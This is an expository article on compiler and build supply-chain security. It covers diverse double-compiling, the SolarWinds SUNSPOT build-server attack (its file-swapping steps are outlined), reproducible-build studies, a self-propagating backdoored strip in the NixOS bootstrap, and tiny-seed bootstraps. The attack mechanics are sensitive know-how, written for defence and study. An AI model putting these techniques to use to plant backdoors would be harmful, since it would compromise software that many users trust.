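DDC checks whether a binary matches its source, so it won't detect a backdoor written in the source. Someone still has to read s_A, though that is far easier than reading machine code. The same applies to milder unwelcome behaviour. In 2016 people discovered that an updated version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled, and Wheeler doubts that DDC would normally catch such additions.

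The parent's source needs just as much attention. In what Wheeler calls a pop-up attack, the attacker puts self-copying code into the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. Version 2 compiles version 3, so the backdoor survives only in version 3's binary. A tester who uses the source of version 2 as s_P but reads only the source of version 3 will miss the backdoor. The binaries will match because the malicious code goes from s_P into stage 1 and from there into stage 2.

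Wheeler advises repeating DDC for every release before anyone uses that release to compile the next one. This is only realistic if the test runs automatically. *Diverse Double-Compiling in a CI/CD environment*, a student project by Christensen at KTH in Stockholm, explores the idea of building DDC into the systems that developers use to compile and test each change.

A pass also applies only to the file that was tested. Another binary with the same name and version number may be infected, so whoever reports a pass should publish cryptographic hashes of the binary and its source so that users can check that they have the same file. An infected operating system could also supply a clean copy of A for the test and run a different one. To address this, Wheeler suggests shutting the machine down and reading its disk from another computer.

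DDC cannot detect a backdoor in anything that both builds share. Malka, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) that DDC normally varies only the compiler. If both builds use the same backdoored copy of strip, which runs after the compiler, it adds the same bytes to A and to stage 2. Wheeler had allowed for this in principle. The tester can define "the compiler" more broadly, so that A includes the linker, the libraries or even the whole operating system, and can run DDC on a separate machine with different tools. But the tester then needs the source of everything included in A and has to reproduce every file exactly, which is hard given how much trouble one GCC library caused.

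### How independent the second compiler is

The tester can choose T after the attacker has acted, which is a big advantage. To be safe from DDC, an attacker would have to infect every compiler that anyone might choose, and every infection would need to have the same effect on the bytes of stage 2. Wheeler notes that in computer security it is usually the defender who has to protect everything.

He suggests several ways to use this. T should share no code with A, and ideally no version of A or P should ever have compiled T, since that version could have hidden something in it. An old compiler is a good choice if the tester can be sure of having an original copy, because its developers could hardly have prepared an attack on a compiler that did not exist yet. T can run on a different processor and operating system. The tester can also rename variables and reorder statements in s_P before T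 compiles it, which would defeat a backdoor that matches exact lines of text, as Thompson's did. The best choice may be a private compiler that nobody else has seen. It can be slow and crude because it only has to compile one program.

Private compilers have become much cheaper to create. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 AI agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler for about $20,000. It can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. Using an AI-written compiler as T in a DDC test is an obvious thing to try, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

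Such a compiler might not be fully independent. InfoQ (2026) reports that while the agents worked on the Linux kernel, Carlini used GCC as a reference and had it compile part of the kernel. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) adds that the model's training data almost certainly included the source of GCC and of Clang, the other leading open-source C compiler. Chris Lattner, who created Clang, wrote in a review published by Modular that the new compiler's design documents showed detailed knowledge of earlier compilers. He found nothing wrong with that and said he had learned from GCC himself.

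A trusting-trust backdoor exists only in binaries, so a model can't have learned about one by reading GCC's source. For DDC, the ancestry of the new compiler's binary is a more serious concern. The agents wrote their compiler in Rust, and the usual Rust compiler relies on LLVM, a large body of C++ code that people normally compile with Clang or GCC. A backdoor in GCC could in principle have reached the new compiler by that route, though it would have had to recognise several very different programs and pass itself on through each. A tester who worries about this could ask for a compiler written in another language, or build the Rust compiler by a route that avoids GCC.

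Independent authors can also make the same mistakes. In a well-known experiment from the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had several programmers write the same program separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. The question has come up again now that AI can write many versions of a program at little cost. Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, cites a paper with five implementations of one long specification and concludes that the problem of correctness has moved from the code to the specification. Wheeler had already considered Knight and Leveson's result and thought it did little to weaken DDC. He argued that two programmers would not write a self-copying backdoor by accident, and that T has to compile only one program correctly, whereas Knight and Leveson tested their versions on a million inputs. His reply holds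 for accidental errors, but it would be weaker if the same AI model wrote both A and T, because an attacker who could influence that model might compromise both.

Accuracy is a more immediate problem. Regehr (2026) cites early tests in which Carlini's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from one testing tool and 5 of 101 from another. Such a compiler might well fail to compile a program as large as GCC correctly. In DDC, however, an error like that would most likely cause a crash or a mismatch, as the bug in tcc did, and the tester would lose time looking for an attack that isn't there. To hide a real backdoor, the error would have to produce exactly the bytes that the attacker had put into A.

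## The SolarWinds build server and reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling tests a compiler, but an attacker can leave the compiler alone and give it different source code to compile. This happened at SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps businesses and government agencies monitor their networks. For several months in 2020, the company shipped Orion updates containing a backdoor that was never in its source code repository.

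### How SUNSPOT altered the build

The attackers put a program, which investigators named SUNSPOT, on the build server where SolarWinds compiled Orion. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms that investigated the attack, the program started whenever the server did and checked every second whether Microsoft's build program was running. If the build program was compiling Orion, SUNSPOT took these steps:

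1. It calculated the hash of one Orion source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, and gave up if this was not the version that the attackers had prepared for.
2. It saved a copy of the file and put an altered version in its place before the compiler read it.
3. It waited while the compiler turned the altered file and the rest of Orion into a binary.
4. It put the original file back and deleted the saved copy.

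The altered file contained a backdoor, now known as SUNBURST, and a few extra lines in an ordinary Orion routine to start it. The attackers took care not to break the build, because a failure would have sent SolarWinds' developers looking for the cause. The hash check kept SUNSPOT from putting an outdated file into a newer version of Orion. The attackers also turned off compiler warnings for their own lines, and they probably had a way to stop SUNSPOT without interrupting a file replacement.

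SolarWinds then signed the finished file as usual. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on one backdoored file to 24 March 2020. The signature was genuine, so customers who checked it correctly concluded that the file came from SolarWinds.

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. Its later report, *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, found that the attackers had access to its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into an Orion release. The backdoor went into releases from March to June 2020, and the attackers removed it from SolarWinds' systems in June. SolarWinds learned of the attack only on 12 December, after the security company FireEye had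 found intruders in its own network. SolarWinds and two outside security companies had earlier investigated suspicious behaviour at one customer without finding the backdoor.

As many as 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them, partly because some customers never installed the update or ran it on servers without internet access. The attackers entered the networks of nine federal agencies, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, identifies the attackers as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service and their main purpose as espionage.

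### Why the source looked clean

Let R be the source in the repository, R′ the copy with the altered file, and C the compiler. Customers believed they were running C(R) but were running C(R′).

As with Thompson's login backdoor, even a flawless review and proof of R would not have applied to C(R′). Repeating the proof on the build server would probably not have helped either, because SUNSPOT replaced the original file only during a build. A proof checker would have had to read the file while the replacement was in place.

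Testing the compiler would also have been useless. C translated R′ faithfully, so it would have passed diverse double-compiling, and even a verified compiler would have produced the same backdoor. But SUNSPOT was weaker than Thompson's backdoor in one respect, because it had to be running on the machine during every build, whereas Thompson's travelled inside the compiler binary. Anyone who compiled R on a clean machine would have obtained a clean Orion and could have compared it with the signed one.

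### Comparing independent builds

This comparison is only informative if two honest builds give the same result, which they often don't. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, call a build process reproducible if, once someone has fixed the version of the source and of everything needed to build it, every build gives bit-for-bit identical files in any environment. Let s be the source, t the toolchain and other build dependencies, and e everything else about the machine, such as its clock, its directories and its number of processors. The requirement is then

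build(s, t, e₁) = build(s, t, e₂) for all e₁ and e₂.

If this holds, anyone with s and t can build the binary and publish its hash. A user who downloads the vendor's binary compares its hash with the published ones before running it. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe two ways to decide which hash to believe. Users can rely on a few parties they trust, or accept the hash that more than half of a larger group of rebuilders report. Under the second rule, an attacker would need to control at least half of the group.

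Rebuilders also have to know exactly what t was. The Linux distribution Debian records this in a `.buildinfo` file for each package, which lists the source version, the version of every build dependency and the hashes of the finished files. A second builder installs the same versions, repeats the build and compares the hashes. By signing a `.buildinfo` file, a builder states that they built this source in this environment and obtained these hashes.

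Unlike Wheeler's method, which checks only compilers, reproducible builds can be used to check any program, but rebuilders have to use the vendor's version of the toolchain.

The idea took a long time to catch on. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, trace it to the company Cygnus, which made its versions of the GNU tools reproducible in the 1990s. When Debian's developers discussed the idea in the early 2000s, many thought it couldn't be done for a whole distribution. Bitcoin's developers made their main program reproducible in 2011 so that nobody could slip in code to steal users' money, and the developers of the Tor Browser followed two years later. Those successes persuaded Debian's developers to try.

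### Why honest builds differ

Suppose Alice and Bob build the same small C program with the same compiler. The program prints the date it was compiled and the path of its main source file, using C's built-in names `__DATE__` and `__FILE__`. Its build script links every source file in the directory, in whatever order the operating system lists them. The script also prepares German and French messages in parallel and adds each set to the program as soon as it is ready. Alice builds the program on 3 May 2026 and Bob on 4 May.

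| Cause | Alice's binary | Bob's binary | Remedy | Both binaries afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | `May 3 2026` | `May 4 2026` | Use the date of the last source change | `May 1 2026` |
| Path | `/home/alice/app/main.c` | `/home/bob/app/main.c` | Replace the start of the path with a dot | `./main.c` |
| File order | main, log, net | net, main, log | Sort the file names before linking | log, main, net |
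| Parallelism | French, German | German, French | Sort the results before adding them | French, German |

Before the remedies are applied, the two hashes are completely different, and Alice can't tell from them whether Bob's build contains a different date or a backdoor. Afterwards the files should be identical, so any difference deserves attention.

The first two remedies have standard forms. The Reproducible Builds project, which began in 2014 to make all of Debian reproducible, introduced a setting, `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, that sets the date that build tools use. For 1 May 2026, Alice and Bob would both set it to 1777593600, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The project also worked with GCC's developers on an option, `-ffile-prefix-map`, that shortens paths.

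Lamb and Zacchiroli give several other causes. Archives store the name of the user who created them, and some programming languages return the items of a table in arbitrary order. Unused areas of memory can end up in a binary, as they did in Wheeler's test of tcc. The remedies are to set the owner to a fixed value, sort the items and fill the unused areas with zeros.

The developers of Bitcoin and Tor avoided many of these problems by building in a standardised virtual machine. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer fixing the programs and tools, because virtual machines slow down builds and don't stop parallel jobs from finishing in a different order each time.

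To find such problems, Debian's test system builds each package twice and changes more than 30 things between builds. For example, it sets the clock 18 months ahead for the second build and reverses the order in which the file system lists files. When the results differ, a tool called diffoscope unpacks them, including archives inside archives, and shows the differences in readable form.

The developers of Go, Google's programming language, have applied these remedies thoroughly to its toolchain. Since version 1.21, released in August 2023, only the source code affects the contents of Go's official toolchain. Cox, who led the project at the time, explained that the builder's operating system, processor, working directory and the older Go compiler that starts the build no longer matter. The older compiler compiles the new one, which then recompiles itself, so the starting compiler leaves no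 trace in the final files. One of the harder jobs was to stop the build from depending on the C compiler and linker installed on the builder's machine. Someone who rebuilds Go from an unrelated starting compiler also gets a form of diverse double-compiling.

### How much software is reproducible

Sceptics have long said that reproducible builds work only for selected critical programs or strictly curated distributions. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, tested this on nixpkgs, a collection of tens of thousands of packages for the package manager Nix. Nix builds each package in an isolated environment from a complete list of inputs. The researchers took 17 snapshots of the collection from July 2017 to April 2023, carried out 709,816 builds and compared the results with the binaries the project had distributed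 at the time.

Over 99% of the packages still built, and between 69% and 91% were identical to the originals, a share that tended to rise over time. The exception was June 2020, when an update to Python's package installer, pip, changed how it compiled Python files and only 6% of the Python packages matched. By April 2023, 98% of Python packages matched, while Haskell packages remained at around 60%.

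Malka and colleagues also looked for the causes of the failures. They did all their rebuilding in 2024, and none of the original builds dated from that year, so they could find embedded dates by searching the differences for "2024". About 15% of the packages with differences contained an embedded date. Embedded dates and three other causes that they could detect automatically explained only about a fifth of the failures. Developers often fixed the failures by accident. In 93 of 100 randomly chosen fixes, they had not mentioned reproducibility, and most of the fixes came with routine updates.

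Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of testing, the branch that becomes the next release, if nobody can reproduce it. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Debian's *Re: bits from the release team* (2026) adds that there will be exceptions, which developers have to request.

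*Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) gives the latest figure for Debian. In the coming release, Debian 14, builders had reproduced about 98.3% (23,371 of 23,785) of the packages that are the same for every type of processor. These mostly contain things like scripts, documentation and data, so the figure doesn't show how many packages of compiled machine code are reproducible. Those packages matter most for an attack on a compiler.

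Results are much worse where thousands of independent developers upload packages they have built in their own way. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular packages from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They chose only packages written purely in Python and used two existing tools, macaron and oss-rebuild.

| | macaron | oss-rebuild |
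|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Rebuilt at all | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Identical to the published file | 1,092 | 1,131 |
| Share of rebuilt releases | 15.4% | 19.1% |

Each tool therefore reproduced only about one in ten of the releases it attempted. The tools often had trouble finding the right source. For version 1.5.2 of the freezegun package, macaron relied on a provenance attestation, a signed record of how the file was built. The record identified the revision that had started the release process, but a later revision had updated the version number, so macaron built version 1.5.1 instead.

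Many of the other differences were harmless. Each Python package contains a file that names the tool that built it and the tool's version, and another that lists hashes of the package's contents. A newer version of the build tool changes the first file, which changes a hash in the second. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that Python packaging has no defined way to perform reproducible builds. He thinks the people who run the packaging system could provide one without extra work for those who upload packages.

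### Ignoring harmless differences

A security team that investigated every mismatch on PyPI would spend nearly all its time on false alarms, and people who see too many false alarms start to ignore them. Dietrich and White therefore wrote a tool, daleq4py, that removes known harmless differences before it compares two packages. If norm is the function that does this, two packages p₁ and p₂ count as equivalent when

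norm(p₁) = norm(p₂).

For instance, the tool ignores comments and formatting in Python code, as well as the version of a recognised build tool. Among rebuilds whose Python source matched the published package, it accepted 60.2% of those from macaron and 78.9% from oss-rebuild.

This approach is less successful for Java. In *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025) studied 12,283 files that did not match their rebuilt versions. The clean-up rules in oss-rebuild made 9.48% of them match, and the researchers' own, more extensive rules raised this to 26.89%.

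Attackers can also target each rule, because the comparison ignores whatever the rule removes. Sharma and colleagues warn that a careless rule can hide a real difference. Dietrich and White designed their rules to remove only information that cannot affect a package's behaviour, but they checked this by reading the rules, not with a machine-checked proof. They also had to prevent attackers from imitating daleq4py's internal labels, which could have made a malicious package look equivalent to a clean one. Such rules seem reasonable for existing packages. For new ones, it is better to fix the build, because comparing two hashes requires no judgement about which differences matter.

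### Who rebuilds and compares

A reproducible build protects users only if someone repeats it. Outsiders could hardly have repeated Orion's build in 2020, because SolarWinds did not publish its source code. After the attack, the company began building its software in three separate environments with different user credentials and comparing the results. An attacker like the one in 2020 would now have to get into all three. Customers still can't repeat the comparison, so they have to trust SolarWinds when it says the builds match.

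Anyone can be a rebuilder for open-source software, and it need not cost much. Drexel and colleagues set up an independent verifier for the Arch Linux distribution. It checks for new official packages every five minutes and rebuilds them. After the initial round, it could run on a refurbished PC. They report that 75.8% of Arch packages were reproducible in November 2023, a figure from the Reproducible Builds project's tests rather than their own.

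Their verifier found two problems. Sixteen packages related to Certbot, a widely used tool for obtaining the certificates that secure websites, did not match the official versions when rebuilt. The recipe for these packages changed its own version number partway through the build, after using the old number to choose a dependency. The official packages therefore recorded one version of the dependency, while the recipe specified another. The second problem was a timestamp in fwupd, a program that updates devices' built-in software. The researchers sent their fix to fwupd's developers so that every distribution could use it. Neither problem was an attack, but an attack on the build server would have shown up in the same way, as an official package that an outsider could not reproduce.

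Drexel and colleagues noted that few such verifiers existed and that the Reproducible Builds project ran most of them. Malka and colleagues found much the same in 2025. Users benefit only if independent builders publish signed hashes and package managers check each download against them before installation. With few exceptions, this infrastructure did not exist.

*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) supplies part of it for Nix. After someone builds a package, Lila's software signs a report containing the hash of the build recipe and the hashes of the results, and sends it to a central server where others can look it up. The trial version has collected more than 150,000 reports. Many people do the building, but whoever controls the server could presumably withhold a report of a mismatch, though they could not forge a builder's signature. Malka and Engelen regard the central server as a practical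 first step. Lila doesn't yet stop anyone from installing a package that fails to match.

The backdoored Orion file had carried SolarWinds' signature for almost nine months before the company learned of the attack. If rebuilders had published a mismatch within a day, they would have shortened this delay drastically, but customers who had already installed the update would still have been exposed. Preventing that exposure requires a check before installation. The check also has to use the file on the user's own machine, because an attacker who controls a download server could give one victim an altered file and everyone else the normal one.

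### What a match proves

The main criticism of reproducible builds is that a backdoor can be reproducible too. This is correct, and the definition shows exactly where it applies. If b is the binary that a user has downloaded, a match with an honest rebuilder's result establishes that

b = build(s, t).

A matching rebuild shows that toolchain t produces b from source s, but not that s is harmless or that t translates it faithfully. Whether rebuilding reveals an attack therefore depends on where the attacker made the change.

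| What the attacker changed | Does rebuilding reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A source file on the vendor's build server, as at SolarWinds | Yes, if rebuilders take the source from the repository |
| The compiler on the vendor's build server only | Yes, if rebuilders have a clean copy of the same version |
| The finished binary, on a download server | Yes, if users check the file they received |
| A release tarball, but not the repository | Only if someone builds from both and compares (as with xz) |
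| The source in the repository | No |
| The copy of the compiler that everyone uses | No |

For verified software, the proof covers s, and the match means that users no longer have to trust the vendor's build server or the servers that deliver the file. They still have to trust the specification and t.

Adding more rebuilders makes it harder to alter a package alone, because the attacker has to compromise many of their machines, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in a compiler they all use. If ten organisations rebuild a package with the same backdoored compiler binary, all ten will report the same hash, and the attacker doesn't have to compromise any of their machines. Drexel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It also applies to the nixpkgs study, in which the researchers downloaded each package's build environment, including the compiler, from the project's official store of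 ready-made binaries. If one of those tools had contained a backdoor, both the original build and the rebuild would have used it, and the packages would have counted as reproducible.

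## A backdoored strip utility in NixOS and building from a tiny seed

The nixpkgs study treated a backdoor in a tool that every builder shares as only a possibility. In a 2026 experiment, Malka and colleagues, a team of five that included the three researchers behind that study, built one. They altered a single program among the ready-made binaries from which NixOS, the Linux distribution based on nixpkgs, builds everything else. They did not change the compiler, the source code or the build recipes, yet almost every program in the finished system contained their code.

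The backdoored program was GNU strip, which makes binaries smaller by removing debugging information that compilers and linkers leave in them, such as function names. By default, nixpkgs runs strip near the end of every package build. A backdoor in a C compiler can directly affect only the programs that the compiler translates. Strip works on finished binaries, so a backdoor in strip can also affect programs written in Rust or Go.

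### How each strip infected the next

A distribution needs a compiler to compile its first compiler, so it starts from ready-made binaries called its bootstrap seed. The nixpkgs seed in this experiment held about twenty programs, including a C compiler, a shell and the GNU binutils, the package that contains strip. nixpkgs uses them to rebuild the same tools from source in several stages, building strip more than once. None of the final tools refers to any file from the seed.

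This looks like a fresh start, but every newly compiled strip goes through the previous strip before any build uses it. If s is the clean source of strip, then

stripₙ₊₁ = stripₙ(compile(s)).

An uncompromised compiler doesn't prevent this, because the old strip adds the malicious code after the compiler has produced a clean binary. As with a self-hosting compiler, the base case is missing, because strip₀ comes prebuilt in the seed.

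When an infected program starts, the added code runs first. If the program's file name is "strip", the added code copies itself into the programs that strip is about to process. Outside package builds, it also runs the attacker's chosen payload, which in the experiment printed "You've been pwned!". The original program then runs as usual.

Thompson's compiler had to find three exact lines of source code to reproduce. The altered strip only has to check its own file name and reads no source code, so programmers could rewrite strip completely and the new version would still be infected as long as the build passed it through the old one.

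### Which tools can carry the backdoor

Malka and colleagues give three conditions that a tool must meet to spread in this way:

1. The bootstrap uses a ready-made copy of the tool before it builds the tool from source.
2. An older copy of the tool modifies each newly built copy.
3. The new copy later does the same job in further builds.

They checked nearly forty utilities that nixpkgs calls by name when building a package. Apart from strip, only patchelf clearly meets all three conditions. It edits finished programs to set the paths where they look for their libraries. The copying tools install and cp could plausibly carry a backdoor too, since an old copy may put the new one in place, but this depends on each package's installation commands. Other tools in the seed, such as make, sed and tar, meet only the first condition because they don't normally rewrite finished programs.

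A malicious tool can do more than it normally does. An altered make runs throughout the build and can write to the same directories as the compiler, so it could modify the new copy of make once the compiler has finished. An altered tar could change source code while unpacking it. Some of this would be easier to notice, since a log of which programs write to which files would show make editing a binary, which is unusual. The three conditions therefore identify the tools in which the attack is hardest to notice, but a defender shouldn't assume the rest of the seed is harmless.

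Thompson said in his lecture that his attack could be moved to other tools, and David Maynor suggested at a security conference in 2004 that build tools might be the weak point. Malka and colleagues believe they are the first to document a complete attack in which a tool that does not compile code carries the backdoor through the bootstrap of a real distribution.

### Results and limits of the experiment

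The researchers used the infected seed to build the graphical installer of NixOS, a disk image for trying out and installing the system. It contained 1,199 package outputs and 3,799 programs that a user can start, and took up 6.16 GB. Every package built successfully. The researchers could run 3,791 of the programs from the command line, and all of these except Firefox printed the message. Firefox did not print it because its build recipe turns strip off.

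They then ran the NixOS functional tests for the graphical installer. These tests start a complete virtual machine, operate graphical applications and install NixOS from scratch. No test failed, even though infected programs ran throughout.

This is strong evidence that the backdoor can spread widely without breaking anything. The experiment covered one revision of nixpkgs, one type of processor and one run of the bootstrap, and the prototype could not infect shared libraries. The experiment doesn't show how long such a backdoor would survive updates. A new seed made with infected tools would presumably contain an infected strip, but the experiment didn't test this.

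The researchers also deliberately made the prototype easy to find. It displayed a notice on the screen, and the code it added to each file had an obvious label. They point out that a real attacker could infect only later copies of strip and wait, possibly for years, for a particular target to be built.

An attacker must first get the altered strip into the seed. NixOS fixes the exact contents of its seed in advance, so the attacker would have to act before the distribution adopts a new one, for example by breaking into the system that produces it or persuading the maintainers to accept it. NixOS developers had already discussed this danger in 2024, in a forum thread called *Bootstrap-files updates amplify exploit of any package into exploit of every package*. One proposal was to have a program block any change to the seed unless at least three members of a particular team had approved it.

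### Whether existing checks would find it

Malka and colleagues argue that neither reproducible builds nor diverse double-compiling (DDC) would detect their attack. They are right about reproducible builds, because every rebuilder starts from the same infected seed and gets the same infected files.

DDC would also miss the backdoor if the same altered strip processed both sides of the comparison. That happens when the tester changes only the compiler, but Wheeler did not limit the method to that.

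Wheeler discussed the point on a mailing list in November 2009, after the security researcher Gadi Evron objected that the chain of trust extends far beyond the compiler and must end in blind faith. Wheeler answered that his broader definition of "compiler" can include even the operating system. He agreed that the tester must finally trust something, but didn't think this trust was blind, since the tester has checked the original system against a separate one. Evron replied that the tester now has to trust the second system. This is true, but only in the limited sense in which a tester using DDC always trusts the second compiler.

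To apply the wider test to strip, a tester would take a machine with no tools from the NixOS seed and use an independent compiler and an independent strip to build GCC and the binutils from the sources that NixOS uses. This would produce a working GNU strip, though its bytes might differ from those of the NixOS copy. The tester would then use the new tools to build the same sources again and compare the result with the NixOS binaries.

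| Build | Strip that processes the final files | New strip binary | Compared with the NixOS copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original NixOS build | Infected | Clean program plus added code | (same file) |
| DDC with only the compiler changed | Infected | Clean program plus added code | Match |
| DDC with the compiler and strip changed | Rebuilt with independent tools | Clean program | Mismatch |

Using a different strip for the second build isn't enough, because the next attacker may alter patchelf instead. If both builds use the same altered patchelf, both outputs will contain its additions, and comparing them won't reveal the tampering. The second build therefore needs a different compiler, linker, strip, patchelf, copying tools, shell, make and tar, since a malicious copy of any of these could alter the output. Preferably, it also runs on a different kernel, the core of the operating system,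 because every program reads and writes its files through the kernel.

Comparing builds from different seeds is harder in NixOS. Jansen (2025) explains in *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS* that the package manager Nix stores each package in a directory whose name includes a hash of everything that went into building it. Programs contain the directory names of the libraries they use. If the tester starts from another seed, all these names change, so even two builds without a backdoor will differ. The tester would have to reuse the original names in the second build or replace them before comparing the builds. Wheeler had a smaller version of this problem when GCC put the name of its working directory into the binary.

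The claim is correct for DDC as people usually carry it out, but too strong for the method in general. Malka and colleagues didn't run either version of the test against their attack. Someone who suspects only strip could more simply take a program just before strip processes it, run the same version of strip from an unrelated distribution on it with the same settings, and compare the two outputs. That would expose the added code in a few minutes, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor in any other tool.

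### From 250 MiB to a few hundred bytes

Developers can also try to remove the seed's large binaries, so that there is no ready-made strip to infect. The Bootstrappable Builds project tries to reduce the number and size of such binaries across free software. The most complete example is GNU Guix, a package manager and Linux distribution that follows the same principles as Nix.

Courtès (2022), one of Guix's developers, writes that distributions such as Debian traditionally built a new version of GCC with the GCC from their previous release. Guix can't do this because its recipes have to describe every step from the beginning. For years the recipes began with a seed of about 250 MiB of ready-made binaries, including GCC, the binutils and the C library. The Guix project called this seed "practically non-auditable".

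In 2017, Janneke Nieuwenhuizen and others set out to remove these binaries. They halved the seed in 2019 and, according to Guix's *Bootstrapping*, cut it to a quarter of its original size in June 2020. In April 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced the final step, which left more than 22,000 packages rooted in a 357-byte program.

That program, hex0, does almost nothing. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the bytes they stand for. One line of its source code is

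`58 # POP_EAX ; Get the number of arguments`

and hex0 ignores everything after the `#` and writes a single byte with the hexadecimal value 58. An x86 processor treats this byte as an instruction to fetch a value from a part of memory called the stack. In effect, the programmer has done the assembler's work by hand.

Writing larger programs this way would be very tedious, so Guix uses hex0 only to build a slightly more convenient tool. In the main steps up to modern GCC, listed below, each program builds or runs the next.

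| Program | What its source looks like | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Hexadecimal digits and comments | Turns digits into bytes |
| hex1 and hex2 | Hexadecimal digits, later with labels | Let programmers mark places in a program with labels |
| M0 | Hexadecimal digits with labels | Lets programmers write instructions by name |
| cc_x86 | Assembly | Compiles a very small part of C |
| M2-Planet | A small part of C | Compiles enough C to build Mes |
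| Mes | Simple C | Runs programs in the language Scheme |
| MesCC | Scheme | Compiles C without optimising it |
| tcc | C | Compiles C well enough to build an old GCC |
| GCC 2.95.3 | C | Helps to build later versions of GCC |
| GCC 4.9.4 | C and C++ | Helps to build modern GCC |

Without labels, a programmer who wants the processor to jump to another part of the program has to count the bytes in between and write down the distance. Adding one instruction can make many of these distances wrong. hex1 and hex2 calculate these distances, which makes it practical to write an assembler and then, with the assembler, a very simple compiler.

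GNU Mes, which Nieuwenhuizen wrote for this purpose, fills the gap between such simple tools and real C compilers. It has two parts that can build each other: Mes, a Scheme interpreter of about 5,000 lines of C, and MesCC, a C compiler written in Scheme that runs on Mes. On their own they would form another closed loop, and Guix used to supply Mes as a binary. M2-Planet removed the need for that binary once it could compile Mes from source.

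The bootstrap has to go through old compilers because building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0, and the usual C++ compiler on these systems is GCC itself. Although tcc can't compile C++, it can compile an old GCC written in plain C. Guix's developers also needed early versions of the C library because newer ones need Python to build. They had to apply 31 patches to the version of tcc they used.

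The strip attack would have no place to begin here. Guix compiles the binutils from source on the way up, so the seed contains no older strip that could infect the first one. A full-source bootstrap also fills the gap that reproducible builds leave, the toolchain t in b = build(s, t). Now t is itself the result of a build that anyone can repeat,

t = build(sₜ, seed),

where sₜ is all the source code along the path. Users can still download finished packages, as most do, and others can check that those packages come from this source.

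### Reading the seed

Running hex0 on its own source code produces hex0 again, but a malicious hex0 could pass that test too. A person can guard against this by comparing the few hundred bytes with the digits in the source and looking up what every instruction does.

In *Trusting trust*, an engineer at the defence company Helsing describes auditing a 256-byte version of hex0. The file has 84 bytes of headers, which tell Linux how to load it, and 172 bytes of code. It makes only five requests to the operating system. The audit included 121 checks and found no hidden functions.

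The reviewers also looked at the next few tools, up to the small C compiler, and compared different versions of the same programs. They found no unnecessary requests to use the network or start another program. They did find some minor faults. For example, the early assemblers don't check whether a file has opened, so a build with a missing file can fail without an error message. This is a company's account of its own review, but the files are public and small enough for others to repeat the work.

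### NixOS and the remaining compilers

Guix was well ahead of other distributions in building from a tiny seed for several years. Jansen's bachelor's thesis of October 2025 showed that NixOS could start from a similar seed. Jansen went further than Guix by using a project called live-bootstrap to build Nix itself from source before using Nix to build the rest of the system.

The bootstrap was a proof of concept and could be awkward to run. In a forum thread also called *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, one user got Linux running before a file failed its hash check. Jansen had moved the source archive to another website, which changed its hash. After this was corrected, the user's virtual machine couldn't download the hex0 seed.

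Other developers had meanwhile been working on a version for nixpkgs, which they merged in January 2026. In *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), a log of the project's chat, they confirm that the old seed archives for x86 processors are gone. The revision that Malka and colleagues attacked still used the old seed, so their attack would not work in the same form against x86 versions of NixOS that include the change. Work on ARM and RISC-V processors was still experimental in January.

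Moving the bootstrap chain to another processor can be hard. GCC 2.95.3 doesn't support RISC-V. The first version that does, 7.5.0, requires a C++ compiler, so it can't take 2.95.3's place in the chain. Guix's developers had to add RISC-V support to older versions of GCC and tcc, and improve MesCC so that it could build GCC 4.6.5.

Languages other than C need their own chains. Courtès reports that Guix builds its Rust, Java and OCaml compilers from source, but in January 2026 the nixpkgs developers still used prebuilt binaries to start the Rust and Go chains. An alternative Rust compiler, mrustc, can start the chain without an existing Rust binary, but its current release at the time supported only Rust 1.74. Reaching the latest version would have required building about twenty versions in sequence, and the chain grows with each new release. A Rust program on NixOS can therefore still depend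 on a compiler binary that nobody has built from the small seed.

### What a tiny seed still leaves on trust

The figure of 357 bytes leaves out a much larger binary. In 2023, Guix still needed a prebuilt copy of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, to direct the first builds and run the shell for the early steps. Guile was about 25 MiB, more than 70,000 times the size of hex0. An altered Guile could change the early tools even if hex0 was clean. Guix acknowledged the problem, and its developers were trying to make the shell run on Mes instead.

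The nixpkgs developers likewise listed what they needed besides source code: the seed, an x86 computer with its firmware, a running Linux kernel and a program that can carry out Nix's build instructions. A malicious kernel could give hex0 different digits from those on the disk, or alter a compiler as the build saved it. live-bootstrap can remove the need for a ready-made kernel and Nix, but the build still depends on the hardware.

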